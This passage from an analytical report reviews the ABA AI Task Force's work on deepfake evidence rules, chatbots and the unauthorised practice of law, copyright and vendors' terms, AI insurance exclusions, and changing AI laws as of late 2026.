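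The committee has a draft rule on deepfakes ready but is still waiting to act. Its version of Rule 901(c) requires less of the challenger than Grimm and Grossman's does, and more of the party offering the evidence. The challenger needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. The party offering it must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the voice will not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool the witness too.

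If the landlord's phone records are enough to open the inquiry, the result depends on how likely the judge thinks it is that the recording is fake:

| Chance that it is fake | Current rules | Grimm and Grossman's 901(c) | Committee's draft 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Jury hears it | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| 50% | Jury hears it | Jury hears it | Judge excludes it |
| 60% | Jury almost certainly hears it | Judge excludes it unless its value outweighs the prejudice | Judge excludes it |

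The last row matters most in criminal trials. A video that supports a defendant's alibi and has a 40% chance of being genuine could create reasonable doubt. Grimm and Grossman's balancing test would let a judge admit it, while the committee's draft would keep it out.

The committee is waiting mainly because few judges have encountered the problem. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026 and received 931 responses, a 45% response rate. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of those judges (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

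The survey is good evidence that deepfake disputes are rare in federal court, but weaker evidence that deepfakes are rare, because it doesn't capture fakes that nobody challenges. One judge's response described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed. Nobody has established that AI made the material, but the court record contains no ruling on its authenticity. The survey also left out state courts, and a Virginia judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

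The Task Force had hoped for reliable technical tools, such as the C2PA standard, which records where a digital file came from. When the committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson of OpenAI, who works with the group behind that standard, said she did not expect there ever to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She also said there is no universal check because companies use different watermarks. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic media. Their companies make such models and the labels for them, so they have an interest in how courts respond, but their warning challenges a basic assumption of the current rules. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) explains that those rules assume judges and juries can distinguish genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the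 process to work.

Five days after the meeting, Brinsa still described Rule 901(c) as an unapproved working draft. Neither new rule is in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, courts are using the existing rules and testing whether they are as adaptable as Grimm and Grossman thought.

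### The justice gap and the four priorities

The Task Force was most hopeful about what AI could do for people who can't get a lawyer. It cited a National Center for State Courts estimate that both sides have lawyers in only 24% of state civil cases. The Legal Services Corporation estimates that low-income Americans get no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Many of these cases involve evictions, protection from abusers, child custody or unpaid wages.

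Generative AI could help in two ways, according to the Task Force. It could let legal aid lawyers serve more people, and it could give people accurate information that they can use themselves. The Task Force set four priorities:

1. Train legal aid staff and volunteer lawyers to use AI, since many seemed to know only its risks.
2. Publicise real examples of its use.
3. Develop quality standards for AI tools.
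4. Make reliable tools affordable for legal aid organisations.

The fourth priority addresses a real danger. AI could widen the gap it is supposed to close if only clients with money and their lawyers can pay for the best tools.

For the second priority, the Task Force pointed to Chien and Kim's 2024 field study of generative AI in legal aid, which was published with 100 use cases. In a 2024 Illinois survey that Williams cites, 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no AI use, though most said their organisations were open to it. A year later, 74% reported using AI. The two figures may come from different groups of people, but the change is too large to dismiss.

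Quality standards have made less progress. The Task Force relied here on Margaret Hagan of Stanford Law School, who asked how anyone could judge a tool's answer to a person facing an eviction notice, a debt lawsuit or a divorce. She wanted concrete criteria for identifying harms as well as benefits, and proposed an initial set in January 2024. According to Williams, the New York State Bar Association acknowledged in 2026 that independent studies and benchmarks of legal AI were still not available. Williams also found that, under New York's guidance, legal aid programs are to track their own error rates. That leaves testing to organisations with little money for it.

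### Chatbots and the unauthorised practice of law

Many people already use unapproved AI tools for legal help. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people filing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT came out. The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the rise.

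State laws generally let anyone provide legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. For example, explaining how long tenants usually have to answer an eviction notice is information, but telling one tenant which defence to raise and drafting the answer is advice. Doing this without a licence may be the unauthorised practice of law. The Task Force's access-to-justice chapter doesn't discuss this restriction, although its second route, direct help for individuals, depends on it. Elsewhere in the Year 1 report, the special advisors' statements include a prediction that digital assistants will give competent legal advice in at least some areas.

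Escher and colleagues tested how often chatbots engage in the unauthorised practice of law. They turned 65 court cases about unauthorised practice in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law into first-person accounts of the victim's problem, each followed by three prompts that invited the kind of help the court had forbidden. They ran each prompt three times under each of two jurisdiction conditions, using 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. An automatic classifier judged 58.4% of the 26,910 responses to contain unauthorised practice. Newer chatbots did more legal work and recommended a lawyer less often.

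The companies' choices seem to explain part of the trend. In its published principles, Anthropic told its chatbot in 2023 to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice and to suggest consulting a lawyer. In the 2026 version, Anthropic compares the chatbot to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, released under the older approach, gave far less legal advice in the tests than Claude Fable 5, released after the change.

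The prompts behind the 58.4% figure were designed to draw out forbidden help, so it doesn't show how often chatbots give such help in everyday use. The figure also counts advice regardless of its quality. To assess quality, four lawyers reviewed ten conversations each. They found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice, and their main worry was that chatbots didn't ask for essential facts. In immigration matters, some suggested steps would have made a person more visible to officials seeking to deport them. Forty conversations are too few to show how often these failures happen.

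The dispute has reached court in *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a "person". In a similar case in 1999, a federal court held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing documents such as wills, practised law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer.

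Those who want to relax the restriction argue that the usual alternative to a chatbot is no lawyer at all. They can also point to research finding that lawyers make more of the complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year. Escher and colleagues would rather authorities enforced both the restriction and consumer protection law. They point out that a client whose lawyer misses a deadline can sue for malpractice or complain to the bar, while a chatbot's user has no such protection. The Model Rules can't fill this gap because they regulate only lawyers.

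Which side is right depends largely on whether people do better with a chatbot than with no help, and the audit didn't test that. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that litigants who draft court documents with AI have worse outcomes, but people with weaker cases may be more likely to end up without a lawyer and turn to a chatbot. As a compromise, some reformers propose letting a chatbot give legal advice after it passes a certification process. To certify chatbots, regulators would need the quality standards that the Task Force called for in 2024.

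## What does it say about risk, insurance and regulation?

The last two subject chapters of the Year 1 report mainly cover the problems of lawyers' clients who build, buy or use AI. The ABA Task Force first separates the risks of designing and developing an AI system from the risks of using one.

Security, privacy, bias and reliability are risks of design and development. An attacker might get a poorly protected model to output customer records from its training data. A developer that scrapes public websites may collect data about people who never find out and so can't ask for its deletion. A hiring tool trained on a company's past decisions can repeat the prejudices in them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates the reliability risk with a miscalibrated inspection system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices.

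The risks of using AI include intellectual property infringement, fraud, disinformation and a lack of human oversight. A company might publish an AI-made advertisement that copies someone's photograph. A criminal might clone a finance director's voice and order a payment. A political campaign might circulate a fake recording of an opponent. A bank might let software refuse loans without human review.

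This division helps a lawyer see who can fix a problem. A bank can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can have an employee review refusals. The division is not clear-cut, though, because a hiring tool that treats applicants fairly in tests may treat them unfairly when an employer uses it for a different job. The Task Force gave no estimate of how likely or costly any of these risks is, so the chapter is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to what to address first.

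### Copyright and vendors' terms

The Task Force warned that creating a work with generative AI carries a significant risk of copyright infringement, because many developers trained their models on material from the internet without regard to who owned it. This conflates whether the developer infringed by copying works for training with whether a user's output is too close to an existing work. A user whose output doesn't resemble anyone's work doesn't infringe just because the developer did.

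Courts have since begun to rule on whether training AI on copyrighted work is infringement. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The Task Force had written that the photo agency Getty Images "proved" infringement by showing AI images with its watermark, but no court had ruled on that in 2024. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of Getty's case against Stability AI, though it found limited trademark infringement over the watermarks.

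Users might not own what an AI tool generates. The Task Force reported the US Copyright Office's position that copyright doesn't protect works generated by AI. The Office added in January 2025 that a person's own edits or arrangement can qualify for protection, but prompts alone are not enough. So a company may be unable to use copyright to stop a rival from copying its AI-generated illustration.

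People who type or upload material into an AI tool usually grant its provider a licence to use that material. Under the ChatGPT terms the Task Force quoted, OpenAI could use inputs and outputs "to provide, maintain, develop and improve our Services". Users could opt out of model training but not the other uses.

Suppose an engineer pastes a secret manufacturing process into a consumer chatbot. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Task Force warned that the provider had no duty of confidentiality. A competitor could later argue that the company had given its secret away. If the engineer also pasted in a supplier's drawings, the company may have purported to license something it had no right to license.

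The Task Force advised paying attention to the terms before using a tool. That may not be enough, since Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research found people don't understand terms of use well, even though the terms are legally binding.

The Task Force's risk working group was reviewing AI terms of service and documents such as system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. It expected to publish a white paper in the following bar year.

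That white paper doesn't seem to have appeared. It is missing from So's list of the Task Force's work and from the ABA Governmental Affairs Office's list in ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*. Neither list is presented as complete, but both include the webinars and the law school survey, so they would probably have included a finished white paper.

Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) have since compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, and found that they varied substantially. Newman and Sawicki (2026), who describe *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* as the first study of such terms at scale, point out that terms can shift legal risks and costs and "eliminate entire causes of action", which is a bigger problem for users than the licence that worried the Task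 Force.

In a related project, the Task Force was working with young business lawyers on model contract terms. *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum* (Rubin, Lutz and colleagues, 2024), which came out of that project, is a set of terms that a company can attach to its main contract with an AI supplier. The terms help only a buyer with enough bargaining power to make the supplier sign.

### Which insurance pays for an AI loss?

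The Task Force matched the main kinds of AI loss to types of insurance:

- For data leaks, it recommended cyber insurance that expressly covers AI systems. Employment practices insurance may also pay if the data concerns employees or job applicants.
- For AI-enabled fraud, such as a payment ordered by a cloned voice, it recommended crime insurance.
- For copyright claims over AI output, it recommended technology errors-and-omissions insurance (tech E&O), which covers mistakes in technology products and services.
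- For faulty systems, it recommended product liability insurance for AI providers and performance guarantees such as Munich Re's aiSure, which insures against the failure of a model.
- For risks from vendors, it recommended indemnity clauses, in which the vendor promises to cover the customer's losses, and clauses that require the vendor to carry insurance.

When the report came out, many ordinary policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". This began to end in July 2025, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for the US market, published optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. The broadest applies to commercial general liability insurance, the basic liability policy for businesses, and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of"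 generative AI. Another applies to product liability insurance, which the Task Force had recommended for faulty systems.

Suppose a furniture shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a tall bookcase doesn't need to be fixed to the wall, and the bookcase falls and injures a child. General liability insurance would normally cover the shop, but if the policy included ISO's broadest exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay. The shop's cyber policy probably wouldn't help, because nobody stole data or broke into a system.

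Insurers have moved quickly to make these exclusions available. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found no generative AI exclusions in state insurance filings in mid-2025 but 4,078 state-level records by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. One insurer can account for dozens of records, and a filing doesn't show that the insurer has attached the exclusion to anyone's policy. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

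The insurer Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion than ISO's for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. ISO's definition is limited to systems that can create content or responses. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) reprints Berkley's definition, which extends to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, that includes an email spam filter. Jones Day, a law firm writing for policyholders, argues that courts should read such exclusions narrowly, but no leading case had tested the point by July 2026.

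Some of the Task Force's advice has held up better than the rest. According to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, another law firm's guide for policyholders, cyber insurance is still the most stable source of cover, and some insurers have confirmed that it extends to deepfake fraud. The advice on copyright claims looks less reliable, because some technology errors and omissions insurers reportedly decline to cover AI output. Several insurers have also added "absolute" AI exclusions to management policies, including employment practices insurance.

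Fenwick worries most that each policy will cover only part of an AI loss, leaving gaps between policies. The Task Force had advised companies to consider their insurance as a whole, which matters more now than it did in 2024.

Some insurers sell AI cover separately. The Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, describes a policy from the start-up Testudo in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The policy would cover injuries caused by relying on AI output, as in the bookcase example, but Testudo didn't plan to insure generative AI developers. In Britain, some insurers are adding AI cover to their ordinary policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

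The advice on vendors also has a weakness, because an indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay, and the vendor's insurance may now exclude AI too. A customer who accepts the vendor's standard terms may not get an indemnity at all.

The Task Force left out malpractice insurance, the policy that matters most to its readers. In *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*, Bolivar reports a survey of 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the 200 largest US law firms. Seven had seen AI-related claims increase in the past year. Most law firm policies have no express AI exclusion, according to IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*.

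That doesn't guarantee payment. Crawford (2026) warns in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that an insurer might argue that a lawyer who filed AI output without checking it never provided a "professional service". Checking citations may therefore protect a lawyer's insurance coverage as well as the client.

### The laws in the governance chapter

Several of the measures that the Task Force described in 2024 have changed a great deal:

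| Measure | What it did, as of August 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Set federal policy on safe AI, including testing, security and civil rights | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Gave organisations a voluntary way to identify and measure AI risks | It is still available and still voluntary. |
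| Colorado AI Act | Required reasonable care against discrimination by "high-risk" systems, from February 2026 | Lawmakers delayed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and stopped them from blaming AI for consumer law violations | It is in force, with a disclosure duty that lawmakers narrowed in 2025. |
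| EU AI Act | Set duties for high-risk systems and required labels on deepfakes | It is partly in force. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. |

Congress has not replaced the executive order with a general AI law. It did pass the narrower Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated images, without their consent. Bills introduced since 2024 include the No Fakes Act, which the ABA supports, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing of the most advanced models before release. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged federal agencies to use more AI, and an executive order that December set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

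The governance chapter ends with five principles of "responsible AI". AI should serve human needs and rights, humans should be accountable for its effects, and AI should be safe and secure. People should be able to understand how it reaches decisions, and it should meet ethical standards of fairness even where the law doesn't require them. The Task Force called these principles "aspirational" but expected them to become best practice whatever the law required.

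The difference matters to a job applicant rejected by an AI hiring tool. She can't sue an employer for breaking a principle of transparency. Even under Colorado's original act, only the state's attorney general could have enforced its duties. Her best chance is probably ordinary employment discrimination law, which applies whether a manager or a program turned her down. The Task Force noted that four federal agencies had said in 2023 that their existing powers covered automated systems. Utah's rule against blaming AI rests on the same idea, and both support the Task Force's general view that existing rules can govern new technology.

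Voluntary standards can also gain legal force indirectly. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds and deals with a violation through its own review may have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance. A client with limited time therefore has more reason to adopt NIST's framework than the five principles, which are too general for anyone to check compliance with.

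### Severe risks and who pays for harm

The Year 1 report mentions California's Senate Bill 1047 once, by name only, in a footnote on pending state bills. The bill was the most prominent American attempt at the time to regulate severe AI risks. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter law, Senate Bill 53, which has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026.

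The report gives only a little more attention to the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Task Force interviewed the institute's director for a webinar and explained that the institute would study AI risks, but didn't discuss which dangers it should test for or what should happen if a model failed. In the risk chapter, the Task Force came closest to discussing such dangers when it remarked that AI may eventually carry out cyberattacks "that humans can't yet envision".

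A report on legal practice didn't need to discuss catastrophic risks at length. But the governance chapter covers AI law in general, and a lawyer who relied on it would hardly have known that legislators were debating those risks.

In the Year 2 report, several contributors went further, warning that sudden advances to human-level or superhuman AI could catch legal institutions unprepared, with potentially catastrophic consequences, according to LawNext. The Task Force also asked who should be responsible when an AI-driven decision causes harm: the developer, the data supplier, the organisation that deployed the system or the person who relied on it. It expected courts to settle many such questions case by case and predicted more litigation.

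Case-by-case decisions let judges consider what each party knew and could have prevented, without having to guess how the technology will develop. Since 2023, ABA policy has taken a similar approach, holding organisations accountable for harm unless they took reasonable steps to prevent it. In Bloomberg Government, Joe Stephens worries about applying old ideas of fault to AI. His concern is a reason to expect difficult cases, but it doesn't show that legislators would find better answers.

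A more serious difficulty is that courts can develop the law only from cases that reach them. If a vendor's terms have removed a customer's right to sue, no judge will decide who was at fault. If an insurance exclusion applies, an injured person may win against a business that can't pay. For the catastrophes some contributors feared, a ruling would come too late to prevent the harm, and the damages could exceed what any company or insurer could pay.
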